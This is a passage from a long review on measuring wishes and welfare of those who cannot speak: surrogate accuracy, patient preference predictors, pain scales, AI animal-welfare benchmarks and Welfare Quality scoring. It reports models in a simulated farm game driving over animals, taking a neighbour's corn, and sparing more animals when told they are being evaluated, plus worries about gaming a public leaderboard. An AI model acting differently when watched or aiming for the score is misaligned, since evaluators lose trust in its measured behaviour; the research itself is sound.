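*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) reviewed 16 studies and found that surrogates correctly predicted patients' choices 68% of the time. In one scenario, patients imagine that a stroke has left them in a coma and on a breathing machine, and that after a few months the doctor thinks recovery is unlikely. They say whether doctors should try to restart their heart if it stops, and their surrogates separately predict the answer. The studies covered 151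 scenarios and 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, who gave 19,526 paired answers.

Surrogates whom the patients had picked themselves did no better than next of kin, and neither did those who had already discussed treatment with the patient. Doctors did even worse in several studies, according to a follow-up paper by Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*

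Studies have had mixed results on whether discussing a patient's preferences makes surrogates more accurate. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a review of scenarios involving dementia and similar conditions, found that agreement between patients and surrogates ranged from 33% to 100%, with a median of 71%. In one reviewed study of 50 patient-surrogate pairs, surrogates who had discussed the patient's preferences were 29% more accurate.

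A percentage of correct answers can also make surrogates seem more accurate than they are. A study of 200 pairs, which shares its main title with the 2006 review, *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, asked about treatment for a stroke, including whether the patient would want a clot-dissolving drug rather than no treatment.

| | Patient would want the drug | Patient would refuse it |
|---|---|---|
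| Surrogate predicted "yes" | 191 | 4 |
| Surrogate predicted "no" | 4 | 1 |

The surrogates correctly predicted whether the patient wanted the drug 96% of the time. A stranger who predicted "yes" for everyone would have been right 97.5% of the time, because 195 of the 200 patients wanted it. The surrogates identified only one of the five patients who would refuse, for whom personal knowledge matters most. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.18 for the drug question and about zero for a question about joining a trial.

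Recent Swiss data show the same problem. *I Wish I Knew* (Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2025) compared what 667 people aged 50 or over believed about their partners' wishes with what the partners said. When asked whether their partner would refuse life-prolonging treatment if there was little hope of regaining capacity, 81% were right, 8% were wrong and the rest did not know. Yet about 95% of people in the survey would refuse it, so predicting refusal for everyone would have been right more often.

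Opinion was more divided on resuscitation, which 63% wanted in their current health, and 27% of respondents were wrong about their partner's choice. More than 80% thought they knew their partner's medical wishes rather well or very well. Confident respondents were more accurate on average, so an evaluator should record confidence, but many were still wrong. Some couples may have filled in the questionnaire together, which would inflate their measured accuracy.

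Surrogates' own wishes explain some of the errors. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* concludes that people believe they should follow their partner's wishes but cannot entirely put their own aside.

### Predicting the choice by computer

If making the same guess for everyone can be as accurate as asking a relative, a better-informed guess might be more accurate. In a 2007 paper, Shalowitz and colleagues tried a simple rule, which predicted that a patient would want life-saving treatment if there was at least a 1% chance of ending up able to reason, remember and communicate, and would otherwise refuse it. The rule used no information about the individual patient, but it was right in 78.5% of cases, compared with 78.4% for surrogates.

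Both figures are above 68%, probably because the researchers could apply the rule only to easier scenarios. Many scenarios gave no odds of recovery, so the researchers made the rule depend on whether the wording was positive or negative, which left some room for their own judgement.

The bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler developed the idea into the Patient Preference Predictor in 2014. As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* explains, a large survey would record people's age, religion, education, health and values, along with the treatments they would want in various situations. A statistical model would learn which characteristics go with which choices. Doctors could then enter an incapacitated patient's details and get the probability that she would want a treatment.

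In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) proposed predicting a patient's preferences from her own words. Developers would further train a large language model on her emails, medical records, social media posts or answers to questionnaires. Relatives and doctors could then ask it what she would probably choose, how strongly she would feel about it, and how much she would want her family involved.

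Nobody has yet reported a full test comparing this proposal with relatives. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues wrote in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (April 2026) that they were still working on a detailed prototype. Other researchers have tested parts of the idea.

*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (Starke and colleagues, 2025) is the closest test. It used survey answers from 1,811 Swiss participants to predict whether each person would want resuscitation. One model used only demographic data, another used information likely to be in medical records, and a third added personal preferences. All three predicted more accurately than the participants' partners, and the best was right 70.6% of the time on people who were not in its training data.

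Meier's sample came from the same Swiss survey, and 63% of the people in it wanted resuscitation. If the larger sample was similar, the best model was only about seven percentage points more accurate than predicting "yes" for everyone. Partners could also reply that they had no idea, whereas the model always produced a prediction, so the size of its lead over partners may depend on how the researchers counted those replies.

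In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues tested GPT-4, now an old model, on 50 synthetic patients based on real responses from people with a history of cancer. After seeing 28 of a patient's choices between two treatments, GPT-4 correctly predicted 70.5% of the other 20 choices. The researchers call this accuracy comparable to that of surrogates, but no relatives answered the same questions.

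The figure was higher in a study by Sim, Foong and colleagues, *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025), where 15 participants agreed with an AI agent acting as their proxy in 86.7% of cases. But agreement is a weaker test than prediction if people see the agent's answer before choosing their own.

Personal data do not always improve a language model's predictions about a person. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) tested how well models could predict an individual's views on who should receive a donor kidney. Showing them 20 examples of the person's choices barely improved their predictions. A small neural network trained on the same 20 examples reached 82% accuracy, or 76% when people could also say they were undecided, so the examples contained useful information that the language models did not use. Any test of a personalised predictor should compare its accuracy with and without the personal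 data.

### Objections to the predictors

Some critics would object to even an accurate predictor because they think respecting a patient means deciding on the basis of her own reasons, and a prediction drawn from people of her age and religion leaves those out. Earp and colleagues reply that we do not demand this of relatives. A son who remembers what his mother wanted, but not why, can still respect her by reporting it.

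This is a good reply, but some patients may still not want a machine to read their email. Earp and colleagues accept that people should be able to refuse the predictor or limit its sources. They also cite a survey in which only 21.8% of patients still put family involvement first after learning that relatives often do not know their wishes. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates supported using a predictor, although some worried that hospitals would use it to deny expensive care. The other five said they had based their decisions on the patient's best interests, so predicting the patient's preferences would not have helped them.

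Another objection is that group statistics can be wrong about an individual. Suppose 70% of people with a patient's characteristics would refuse a treatment. A model that uses only those characteristics will predict refusal for all of them and be wrong about the other 30%, however large the survey. Defenders can answer that relatives make about as many mistakes, but those mistakes affect different patients. The model will always be wrong about a patient whose views are unusual for her group, while a relative may know her views.

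Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, doubts that the personalised predictor would help such patients. If a patient's messages state her wishes clearly, her family could read them directly. If they don't, the model relies on patterns from other people while still sounding like her. Marchegiani proposes a search tool that finds relevant statements and shows them word for word, with their date and source.

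The dilemma leaves out an intermediate case, in which a thousand messages each reveal a little about the patient's values but none shows which treatment she would want. Earp and colleagues expect a model to pick up the pattern across such messages. Researchers could test this by removing every explicit statement about treatment from a volunteer's messages, training the model on the rest, and checking whether it predicts her answers better than a survey-based model does. If it does not, the search tool is the better choice.

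The search tool also handles old records better. Someone may have written at 30 that she would never want to be kept alive by a machine, and changed her mind by 70. Marchegiani points out that training removes the date of such a statement and whether she was joking. Earp and colleagues note that written instructions can also be many years old, and that a model could include data from the patient's last few weeks. Recent data help only if they contain evidence of her wishes.

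Another weakness of medical records is that they show what hospitals did as well as what patients wanted. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* cites a study in which recorded orders for care matched patients' stated preferences only 30.2% of the time. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) adds that records often contain less information about the preferences of marginalised patients. Black and Hispanic patients are also less likely than white patients to have a do-not-resuscitate order, partly because of historical mistrust. Evaluators should therefore report accuracy for each group, since a good average could hide poor predictions for a minority.

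### Scoring pain in people who cannot describe it

Pain scales try to establish how someone feels now, rather than what she would choose. A person's own report is normally the best measure of pain, but *Faces of Pain in Dementia* notes that such reports are often unreliable in advanced dementia. Infants cannot give one at all. Observers instead score visible and audible signs and add up the points. Sampson, Davies and Vickerstaff (2025), in *Evaluation of the psychometric properties of PainChek in older general hospital patients*, used three such scales:

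| Scale | What it scores | Range | Score that indicates pain |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAINAD | Breathing, distressed sounds, face, body language, response to comforting | 0–10 | 2 or more |
| Abbey Pain Scale | Sounds, face, body language, behaviour, physiological and physical changes | 0–18 | 3 or more |
| PainChek | Face, voice, movement, behaviour, activity, body | 0–42 | 7 or more |

PainChek is partly automated. A phone or tablet scans the person's face for three seconds, and an AI system looks for nine movements linked to pain, such as tightened eyelids or a wrinkled nose. A carer then answers yes or no to 33 other items. *Pain in people with dementia is a significant contributor to increased professional caregiver burden* analysed 2.1 million PainChek assessments of 89,230 nursing home residents, so errors in the tool could affect many people.

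Researchers can check a pain scale against self-report by asking people with mild dementia to rate their own pain while an observer, who does not know their answers, scores them on the scale. The result is most reliable for people similar to those tested. Infants cannot rate their own pain, so researchers have to test scales during events that are known to hurt. They have tested a version of PainChek during vaccinations, comparing its scores with those from a facial coding system and with observers' ratings.

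Sampson and colleagues compared the adult version of PainChek with other observer scales, but not with self-report, in 63 hospital patients with dementia in London. PainChek's correlation with PAINAD was 0.53 at rest and 0.79 after the patient had moved. Its correlation with the Abbey scale at rest was 0.76. They concluded that PainChek is valid and reliable for these patients.

These correlations show that patients who scored high on one scale tended to score high on another, but the scales disagreed about how many patients were in pain. At rest, PainChek's cut-off indicated pain in 14% of assessments, compared with 40% for PAINAD and 43% for the Abbey scale. A nurse who gave pain relief only to patients who scored above the cut-off would treat far fewer of them if she used PainChek. Without self-reports, we cannot tell whether PainChek missed pain or the other scales overestimated it.

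Some of the patients could perhaps have settled this themselves. Of the 62 with a severity rating, 24 had mild or very mild dementia. Only one of the 63 patients personally consented to the study, but someone who cannot decide whether to join a study may still be able to say that her hip hurts.

When patients were at rest, two people using PainChek chose the same severity category 78% of the time, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.15 because most patients fell into the "no pain" category. Six PainChek items ask about behaviour over the previous week, which hospital staff may not know about. Agreement improved when the researchers dropped these items.

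Regulators can end up relying on the same kind of comparison. The FDA, the American medical device regulator, reviewed PainChek Adult for non-verbal nursing home residents with moderate to severe dementia. According to Innolitics' *PainChek (PainChek Adult)*, developers must show accuracy against "a relevant clinical reference standard", and trained staff should use the tool only alongside other assessments. In the American trial, as PainChek describes it, two raters who could not see each other's scores used the app and the Abbey Pain Scale. If both tools miss pain in a resident who lies still and silent, their scores will match even though both are wrong.

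Fear or confusion can also raise a person's score on an observer pain scale, and facial scoring may fail when an injury or palsy limits how the face moves. Staff can give pain relief and score the person again. A lower score would suggest the person had been in pain, unless the drug just made them sleepy.

### When the people who can answer are different

An error rate measured on people who can answer applies to people who cannot only if the two groups are similar. Stroke, dementia and severe illness may change what someone wants, and a healthy person's answer about life on a breathing machine is partly a guess. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients' preferences about end-of-life care changed unpredictably.

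Suppose a relative predicts a healthy person's yes-or-no answer correctly 68% of the time, and 30% of people reverse their answer when they fall ill. If the relative's mistakes are unrelated to the reversals, the chance of matching the patient's wishes in illness is

0.68 × 0.70 + 0.32 × 0.30 = 0.572, or about 57%.

The second term covers wrong predictions that become right because the patient changes her mind. Whether the later wish should replace the earlier one is a moral question. Substituted judgment usually aims at what the patient wanted when she could last decide for herself.

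Earp and colleagues suggest narrowing the gap by studying people shortly before they lose capacity, and again if they recover. But those who recover may differ from those who do not, and illness may have changed them.

*Paediatric Preference Prediction* (Wilkinson, Savulescu and Earp, 2026) describes a similar problem with children. Hannah Jones, a British girl with heart failure, refused a transplant, then changed her mind and at 18 said she was glad. If she had died after refusing, nobody could have learned whether she would have stood by her decision. Evidence about later regret therefore comes only from survivors, much as a robot's log covers only the cows that remain.

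A person may also be glad of a decision she would not have been willing to make herself. Treatment can change her values, so she may come to endorse whatever others chose for her.

Tests on people who can answer are least informative about people who have never been able to make their own decisions and never will be. Wilkinson and colleagues point out that nobody can check a prediction of what such a person would want if she had full capacity, and that data from other people may not apply to her. They recommend deciding by her best interests and giving some weight to the preferences she shows now.

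### What carries over to animals

A cow is more like these patients than like an adult who once wrote emails about her wishes. The cow's interests remain a better standard than a prediction of what she would have decided, because she has no earlier decisions to honour or to check the prediction against.

These accuracy figures don't apply to animals. Relatives were 68% accurate on mostly life-or-death questions about people whose language and way of life they usually shared. We can't infer from that how well a farmer judges what a cow wants, nor can we infer from PainChek's agreement with other scales how well a camera detects pain in a cow's face.

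The method of measuring error carries over to cows, because their choices can answer some questions. Before a choice test, a researcher could ask the farmer to predict which option each cow will take, and keep the cows' choices hidden until the farmer has finished. The researcher should also score a simple rule that predicts the herd's usual choice for every cow. If 18 of 20 cows choose pasture over the barn, the rule gets 18 right. A farmer who gets 17 right has done worse, unless the evaluator cares most about finding exceptions and the farmer correctly identified the two cows that preferred the barn.

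A farmer who passes this test can predict short-term choices between those options. To find out whether the farmer can also judge the cows' interests, the researcher would need to check other predictions, such as which cows have sore feet, by examining the cows.

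## Testing how AI models treat animals in their decisions

AI models that advise farmers or control equipment make decisions that affect animals. Researchers can test a model's statements about animals, its choices when protecting them means giving something up, and the effects of those choices on the animals. A good result on one measure does not guarantee a good result on the next. For example, a model that controls a milking robot might describe lameness as painful but decide against paying for a vet, or it might pay for a vet who comes too late to help.

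Most tests so far measure what models say, and a few newer ones measure what they do.

### What models say about animals

Kaņepājs and Li (2025), in *Road to AnimalHarmBench*, describe how they and other animal advocates built a test of more than 3,000 questions. AI generated some questions to cover many species and situations, and the rest came from Reddit users. The model under test answers in its own words. Three models (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) then judge whether each answer raises, lowers or does not affect the risk of harm to animals. These models get guidance based on an academic classification of the ways AI can harm animals. The judges tended to score their own answers higher, so the team adjusted for this.

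The judges often disagreed. Commenters on the post pointed out that the correlation between judges was only 0.35 to 0.40, and about 0.5 between human raters. Kaņepājs acknowledged the mediocre agreement and said the judges had received risk categories but no detailed scoring rules. With agreement this weak, a different panel of judges might rank the models differently.

The team chose what to score partly for strategic reasons. They considered measuring speciesism (discrimination based on species) but doubted that AI companies would agree to minimise it. They also considered checking only whether an answer took animals' interests into account, but advocates would have found that too lenient. They settled on risk of harm, partly because an EU treaty already requires governments to pay full regard to animal welfare.

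One commenter objected that the test counts failing to promote an animal's interests as harm, so a model could lose points for helping with a legal request. Another replied that measuring something is separate from deciding how much it should matter. The reply is sound as long as anyone using the score remembers that it measures agreement with a chosen standard.

Sentient Futures' *AnimalHarmBench 2.0* introduced a version of AnimalHarmBench that tests how models reason about animal welfare. Its makers renamed it ANIMA in May 2026, according to *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026), and it now has 26 questions covering 13 ethical dimensions.

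In *Speciesism in AI*, Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues (2025) measured speciesism in 17 models by asking them whether each of 1,003 statements was speciesist and whether it was morally wrong. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the statements, including one praising a pigskin jacket, and three people checked them. On average, the models called 86% of the statements speciesist but only 34% morally wrong. Nair (2026) summarizes the study for Faunalytics in *Speciesist Bias In Large Language Models*.

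Every statement in the set was speciesist, so a model that labelled everything speciesist would have scored 100%. The 86% therefore measures sensitivity, with no matching measure of specificity. The 34% is also hard to interpret, because a model gets full marks only if it condemns every statement, including the one about the jacket, which many people would not condemn.

The models condemned 49% of the statements about fur, 38% of those about hunting, 30% of those about leather and 28% of those about meat. Jotautaitė and colleagues note that this pattern broadly follows Western norms. The pattern is good evidence that models have absorbed those norms, but the statements contain little about how the animals lived, so the scores cannot measure whether a model recognises suffering.

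On a questionnaire designed for people, models expressed slightly less speciesism than people do. But when they had to choose whom to save, they more often picked one human over several animals. When asked to write text, they often justified harm to farmed animals but refused to justify harm to other animals.

### How easily the answers change

Changes to a model that are unrelated to animals can alter its answers about them. *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs and values* (Kim, Street and colleagues, 2026) showed this with three small models. A language model processes text as long lists of numbers. The researchers found a pattern in those numbers that made a model more likely to agree that it was conscious, and added that pattern while the model answered questions, which is called steering. Separately, to estimate what safety training had changed,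 they removed a pattern that leads models to refuse harmful requests.

The models then rated how much of a mind various things have, on a scale from 0 to 10. The last column gives the average ratings from 500 people.

| Subject | Unmodified models | Refusal pattern removed | Steered to claim consciousness | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 4.04 | 5.59 | 7.54 | 6.25 |
| Chatbots | 2.41 | 4.39 | 6.95 | 2.57 |
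| Technology | 1.88 | 3.66 | 6.82 | 1.86 |

Steering made the models more willing to attribute a mind to anything except humans, whose ratings hardly changed. Ratings rose for animals, but they rose even more for machines. The unmodified models rated animals 2.2 points above technology, while the steered models rated them only 0.7 points above. People rated animals 4.4 points above technology. An evaluator who asked only about animals might miss this pattern and conclude that steering had made the models more sympathetic to them.

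Kim and colleagues conclude that training models not to claim consciousness also makes them attribute less mind to animals. Their evidence is indirect, because removing one pattern from a finished model may differ from never training the model that way. They also measured only ratings, and nobody has tested whether steered models would treat animals differently.

Later training on unrelated material can erase a model's gains on a test of how it treats animals. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, a model trained on 3,000 documents about compassion for animals scored 77% on the ANIMA test, compared with 40% for a more common form of training. The advantage disappeared after training on 5,000 unrelated examples. A score therefore applies only to the version tested. Evaluators should repeat the test after each update and include questions about machines to check whether a higher score is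 specific to animals.

### Whether a model will pay to spare an animal

*HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) put nine models in charge of tractors in a simulated farm game. In each game, called a shift, one model controls two tractors that collect corn and take it to a barn. The model chooses which crop to fetch, and an autopilot drives the tractor there. When something is in the way, as it often is, the tractor stops and the model can drive over the obstacle, swerve around it or leave the pasture.

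Driving over an animal or a hay bale uses no extra fuel, while hitting a rock uses 10 extra units and dents the tractor. About 73% of swerves use 2 extra units, 22% use none and 5% use 4 or more. The pasture holds nine farm animals, such as pigs and chickens, and nine wild ones, such as boars and opossums. Each decision goes to a fresh copy of the model with no memory of earlier ones. A program counts the dead animals, so the result does not depend on a judge.

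The models' treatment of rocks and bales helps to explain the animal deaths. Every model avoided at least 99% of the rocks, which shows that the models understood the controls and the prices. The models were told that flattening a bale doesn't harm the tractor, so a model that avoids bales as well as animals may be cautious in general rather than concerned for animals.

Every model played 30 shifts under each of two briefings, neither of which mentioned animals. The neutral briefing listed two criteria for the team's score, crops and teamwork. The morality briefing added a third, whether the driver behaved as a moral agent, without defining "moral".

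| Model | Animals driven over, morality briefing | Animals driven over, neutral briefing | Bales driven over, morality briefing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.4% | 100% | 70% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.9% | 84.6% | 1% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.4% | 100% | 92% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.5% | 98.4% | 95% |
| GPT-5 mini | 5.4% | 91.0% | 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 17.8% | no comparable run | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.7% | 100% | 100% |
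| Mistral Small 3.2 | 88.8% | 92.2% | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini | 98.8% | 98.8% | 99% |

These rates are shares of encounters, and an animal that survives can block the tractor again and be counted more than once. Terra had 712 encounters and GPT-4o mini had only 164. Counting each animal once changes no model's rate by more than 5.5 percentage points. GPT-4o mini killed an average of 5.4 of the 18 animals per shift, because the tractors never encountered the rest.

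Some models drove over animals even when swerving had no downside. GPT-4o mini spared an animal in only two of its encounters. If it could have swerved without any downside in about a fifth of them, it missed nearly all of those chances. Brazilek and colleagues interpreted the transcripts as showing nonchalance rather than cruelty.

The researchers also varied the usual price of a swerve from 1 to 8 units. Sonnet 5 hit 17% of the animals at the lowest price and 38.7% at the highest. This test resembles the weighted-gate tests on cows, except that the model pays the price instead of the animal. The researchers likewise calculated elasticities. When the price rose from 2 units to 8, the share of animals Sonnet 5 spared fell from just over 80% to 61%, an elasticity of about 0.2.

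Elasticity can mislead when it is calculated from deaths. By this measure, Terra had the highest estimated elasticity of the models tested, above 1, although it still spared about 95% of animals at the top price. It killed only three animals at the standard price, so a few more deaths were a large percentage increase.

Fuel limits had little effect in practice. No tractor ran out, and Terra brought in the most corn while killing almost no animals. HarvestBench therefore shows whether models will spare animals when doing so barely affects their main goal, but it can't show what they would do if it meant losing much of the harvest.

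### Wild animals and farm animals

All nine models drove over wild animals more often than farm animals, by between 0.6 and 24.5 percentage points. If each model were equally likely to favour either group, the chance of all nine favouring the same group would be 2 × (1/2)<sup>9</sup>, or about 0.4%. Every model also killed boars more often than pigs.

Brazilek and colleagues suggest that models spare farm animals partly because the animals are worth money. This is plausible, but no model gave that reason in its messages to the crew. The researchers add that a model might treat mice and opossums as pests. The only animals Terra harmed were three boars. It wrote that one was "safe to pass per briefing", although the briefing said only that the tractor would be unharmed.

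This is the opposite of what Jotautaitė and colleagues found in written answers, where models were more likely to justify harm to farmed animals. The two groups of animals differ slightly between the studies, and so do the tasks. People eat pigs and protect many wild animals, which may influence what a model writes. But a tractor driver who kills the family's pig destroys property, which may influence what a model does in the driving task. Testing only a model's written answers could therefore lead to wrong predictions about which animals its decisions would harm.

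### Moral instructions, reasoning and being told of the test

The morality criterion cut kill rates by 61 to nearly 100 percentage points in the six models that reason before answering and had valid results under both briefings. Haiku 4.5 called a pig "just an obstacle that gets flattened for free" without the criterion, but reasoned that a moral agent would avoid hurting it when the criterion was included.

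Every model took the neighbour's corn under both briefings, so the criterion did not prevent it. The game never prompted the models to consider whether they should take the corn, whereas it stopped the tractor and named each animal in its way. An instruction to be moral may work mainly when something draws the model's attention to the harm.

Switching reasoning off under the morality briefing raised Haiku 4.5's kill rate from 4.5% to 94.3% and GPT-5 mini's from 5.4% to 60.9%. Under the neutral briefing, reasoning changed kill rates by at most 8 percentage points, so models apparently needed both a moral criterion and reasoning to apply it. More reasoning lowered Sonnet 5's rate from 20.3% to 10.2%, but Claude Opus 4.8's rate was 0.6% at every setting. The models that reasoned longest did not spare the most animals. DeepSeek and Gemini used the most reasoning per decision, and Gemini's kill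 rate was 16 times DeepSeek's.

The models that killed few animals might have recognized that the game was testing how they treated animals. To check, the researchers told Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5 that the shift was an evaluation. Sonnet's kill rate fell from 19.0% to 10.1%, while Haiku's fell from 7.5% to 5.8%, which could be chance. When the briefing said that the score included their treatment of animals, both rates fell below 1%. The models were able to spare nearly all the animals, so without that statement they were evidently not acting as if animals counted towards the score.

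The briefing also contained four bullet points about driving, left over from an earlier version of the game. Without them, Sonnet 5's kill rate dropped from 17.8% to about 3%, and Gemini's from 38.7% to about 4%. When the researchers replaced the bullets with a passage of equal length that contained no rules, Gemini's rate was still only 4.8%, so the length of the text did not cause the higher rate. Putting back any single bullet also had little effect.

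Brazilek and colleagues overstate their result when they say that operating instructions override the moral one. Sonnet 5 still spared 82% of animals with the operating instructions in place, and the five most merciful models spared more than 94% with or without them. But the operating instructions did change the ranking, since Sonnet 5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini were too close to separate without them. An evaluator should therefore test several versions of the instructions and report the range of results.

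The researchers acknowledge other limits. Models may behave differently outside a game, and a low kill rate does not show that a model cares about animals in general. Claude Opus 5 is missing from the results because a content filter blocked its answers in 26.5% of encounters. The game also names every animal, so it does not test whether a model would consider them unprompted.

*Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (2026) tests whether an AI agent that arranges travel avoids options that exploit animals when it gets a request such as "the most exciting traditional experience in Seville". Of the four models that took both this test and the farm test, Gemini 2.5 Flash did best on travel and worst on the farm, so a score on one test doesn't show how a model treats animals in general.

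### Finding out what a model responds to

HarvestBench could not determine why models spared farm animals more often. In *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026) studied how AI models treat one another, and their method would help with this problem. They placed five models in seven work settings and recorded whether each one helped, comforted or protected another model. They call this behaviour "apparent" welfare regard because it is consistent with concern for the other's welfare but may have another cause, such as a general habit of being helpful.

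The researchers could still find out what the behaviour depended on by changing one thing at a time. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.8 could continue its own task or abandon it to help another model with a difficult proof. The researchers scripted the other model's messages to express five levels of distress. Claude kept working on its own task when the messages expressed moderate distress or less, and almost always helped when the distress was high or extreme.

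In another experiment, Claude was reviewing conversations and could step in when one agent abused another, but doing so would leave other conversations unreviewed. The number left unreviewed varied from 0 to 200. Claude always stepped in when that number was below three and did so less often as it rose. These figures cover only the three test conversations, out of six, in which the number made any difference.

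The researchers also swapped the models' labels to separate the effect of the label from that of the actual model. Claude shared resources 51% of the time with GPT-5.5 labelled as Claude Opus 4.8, but only 15% of the time with Opus 4.8 labelled as GPT-5.5. Only the label had a clear effect. Claude seldom mentioned the label when explaining its choices, so asking for its reasons would probably not have revealed this effect.

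The same approach would work in HarvestBench. Researchers could describe one pig as the family's, another as the neighbour's and a third as a stray that nobody owns. If a model spared the family's pig more often, it would be responding to ownership. They could also describe two cows with the same foot injury, one bellowing and the other standing quietly. A model that called the vet only for the bellowing cow would neglect animals whose pain is hard to see, such as cows that walk normally despite having sole ulcers.

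### Where the standard comes from

In all these tests, the standard comes from people or another model. The AnimalHarmBench judges apply a classification that people wrote, and *Speciesism in AI* gives a model full marks for moral judgement only if it agrees with the paper's authors that every statement is wrong. Cassel and colleagues say they assume that what is good for a person, such as kindness or finishing a task, is also good for an AI model.

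This assumption is hard to avoid when the stakeholders are AI models, since it is uncertain whether they have any welfare. But for farm animals, we can use evidence instead. The 1965 committee condemned chicken-wire floors that hens were later found to slightly prefer. An AI judge that shared the committee's view would have marked down a model for recommending wire floors.

HarvestBench depends less on opinion, because few people would dispute that driving over a pig harms it. But it counts a mouse and a cow equally and records only deaths. Most decisions on a dairy farm instead affect how animals live, and those effects are harder to foresee.

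### A test based on what happens to the cows

A better test would let a model's decisions take effect and then measure the animals' condition. Milking robots suit this test well because their rules are explicit and researchers have measured the effects of many of those rules on cows.

An AI agent could manage a simulated herd of 120 cows and two milking robots for a year. It would set each cow's minimum milking interval, the feed given in the robot, the gates, and how many hours workers wait before fetching a cow that is overdue for milking. It would also choose the alert threshold for a lameness camera and decide when to pay for a footbath or a vet. Its instructions would be to produce milk at low cost, with no mention of welfare.

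The simulator would track each cow's feet, udder, hunger and rest. The agent would receive only what a farmer's software shows, such as visits, refusals, yield and alerts. These records must contain enough information to identify a suffering cow, or the test would penalise the agent for missing suffering it could not have detected.

At the end, the evaluator would score outcomes such as days of lameness, new udder infections, lost rest and deaths. The score should include every cow present at the start, even if the agent culls her.

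Some choices should require weighing the cows' comfort against cost. In the experiment by Ketelaar-de Lauwere and colleagues, for example, a longer gap between feed portions gave cows more rest but used more concentrate. An agent that considered only milkings and feed costs would have no reason to choose the longer gap.

The evaluator should also run the simulation a second time and tell the agent to protect the cows' welfare. This separates what the agent can do from what it does unasked. If D is the harm under the robot's default settings, U the harm when nobody mentions welfare and T the harm when the agent is told to protect it, then

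share of achievable improvement = (D − U) / (D − T).

Suppose the default settings lead to 1,000 cow-days of lameness. The agent reduces this to 850 unasked and to 400 when told to protect welfare. The share of the possible reduction it achieves unasked is 150 / 600, or 25%. The agent could have prevented much more lameness than it did. If the result when told were close to the default, either the agent would lack the skill to reduce lameness or the simulator would leave little room for improvement, and the share would mean little.

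Goodhart's law applies to tests of AI models too. Faunalytics' *CompassionBench* is a public leaderboard meant to pressure AI companies to take compassion for animals seriously. That pressure may improve models, but it also gives companies a reason to aim for the score itself. Evaluators should therefore keep some simulated farms private and change the wording of the instructions between runs.

The simulator could also be wrong. For instance, if its builders treated frequent visits to the robot as a sign of health, an agent could score well without helping the cows. Before anyone uses the simulator to rank models, it should reproduce results from real farms whose data its builders did not use.

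A trial with real cows would be the strongest check of the simulator. Researchers could choose two sets of rules that vets consider safe but the simulator scores very differently, and use each set on one of two similar groups of cows in the same barn. Someone who did not know which group had which rules would examine the cows' feet and udders. If the group with the higher-scoring rules did no better, the researchers would need to correct the simulator before using it to rank models.

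## Reaching a verdict when the measures disagree

A year on a simulated farm would produce separate results for lameness, udder infections, rest and deaths, just as a study of a real farm does. Often some results improve while others get worse. A farmer, supermarket or regulator still has to decide, so someone has to combine the results or find a way to decide without combining them.

### How Welfare Quality combines its measures

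Welfare Quality, the European protocol behind the German comparison of automated farms, is the most elaborate attempt to combine different measures. An assessor collects dozens of measures on a dairy farm, such as the share of very thin cows and how close the cows let a stranger come. Three steps then turn them into one of four ratings.

The first step converts the measures into scores from 0 to 100 for 12 criteria, such as absence of injuries, using curves based on expert opinion. Sandøe, Forkman and colleagues (2017), in *Should the Contribution of One Additional Lame Cow Depend on How Many*, give the scores for lameness. A farm scores 48 if 10% of its cows are severely lame and the rest are sound, 29 if 20% are severely lame, and 21 if 30% are. The first lame cows lower the score most, so a farmer with few of them has a strong reason to keep the number low. But a farmer who cuts severe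 lameness from 30% to 20% gains only eight points.

The second step merges the criteria into four principles: good feeding, good housing, good health and appropriate behaviour. To limit how far a good score can offset a bad one, it uses a formula called a Choquet integral, in which the weights depend on which criterion scored lower. De Vries, Bokkers and colleagues (2013), in *Evaluating results of the welfare quality multi-criteria evaluation model*, give the weights for good feeding. If absence of hunger has the lower score, it gets a weight of 0.73 and absence of thirst gets 0.27. If absence of thirst is lower, the weights are 0.12 and 0.88. A herd with 20 for hunger and 80 for thirst therefore gets

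0.73 × 20 + 0.27 × 80 = 36.2

for good feeding, well below the plain average of 50. With the two scores reversed it gets 27.2, because the experts treated thirst as more serious.

The third step turns the four principle scores into a rating. In the version de Vries and colleagues used, an "excellent" herd needs more than 55 on every principle and more than 80 on two. An "enhanced" herd needs more than 20 on every principle and more than 55 on two. An "acceptable" herd needs more than 10 on every principle and more than 20 on three, and any herd below that is rated "unacceptable".

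### Criticism of the ratings

De Vries and colleagues rated 179 Dutch herds and found 16 unacceptable, 85 acceptable, 78 enhanced and none excellent. They then changed one measure at a time to the typical value in the next class up. Giving the 16 unacceptable herds enough drinkers moved 13 of them to a higher class, including four that rose two classes, while reducing severe lameness moved only one.

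*Sensitivity of the integrated Welfare Quality® scores to changing values* (De Graaf, Ampe and colleagues, 2018) reports a similar imbalance in 491 European herds. Setting the number of water bowls to the best value raised the rating of 20% of herds, compared with 5% for lameness and at most 1% for any single measure of disease. A farmer would therefore often have a better chance of raising a herd's rating by adding a trough than by having hooves trimmed. Lack of water is serious, but the protocol assesses it by counting drinking points, not by measuring thirst in the cows.

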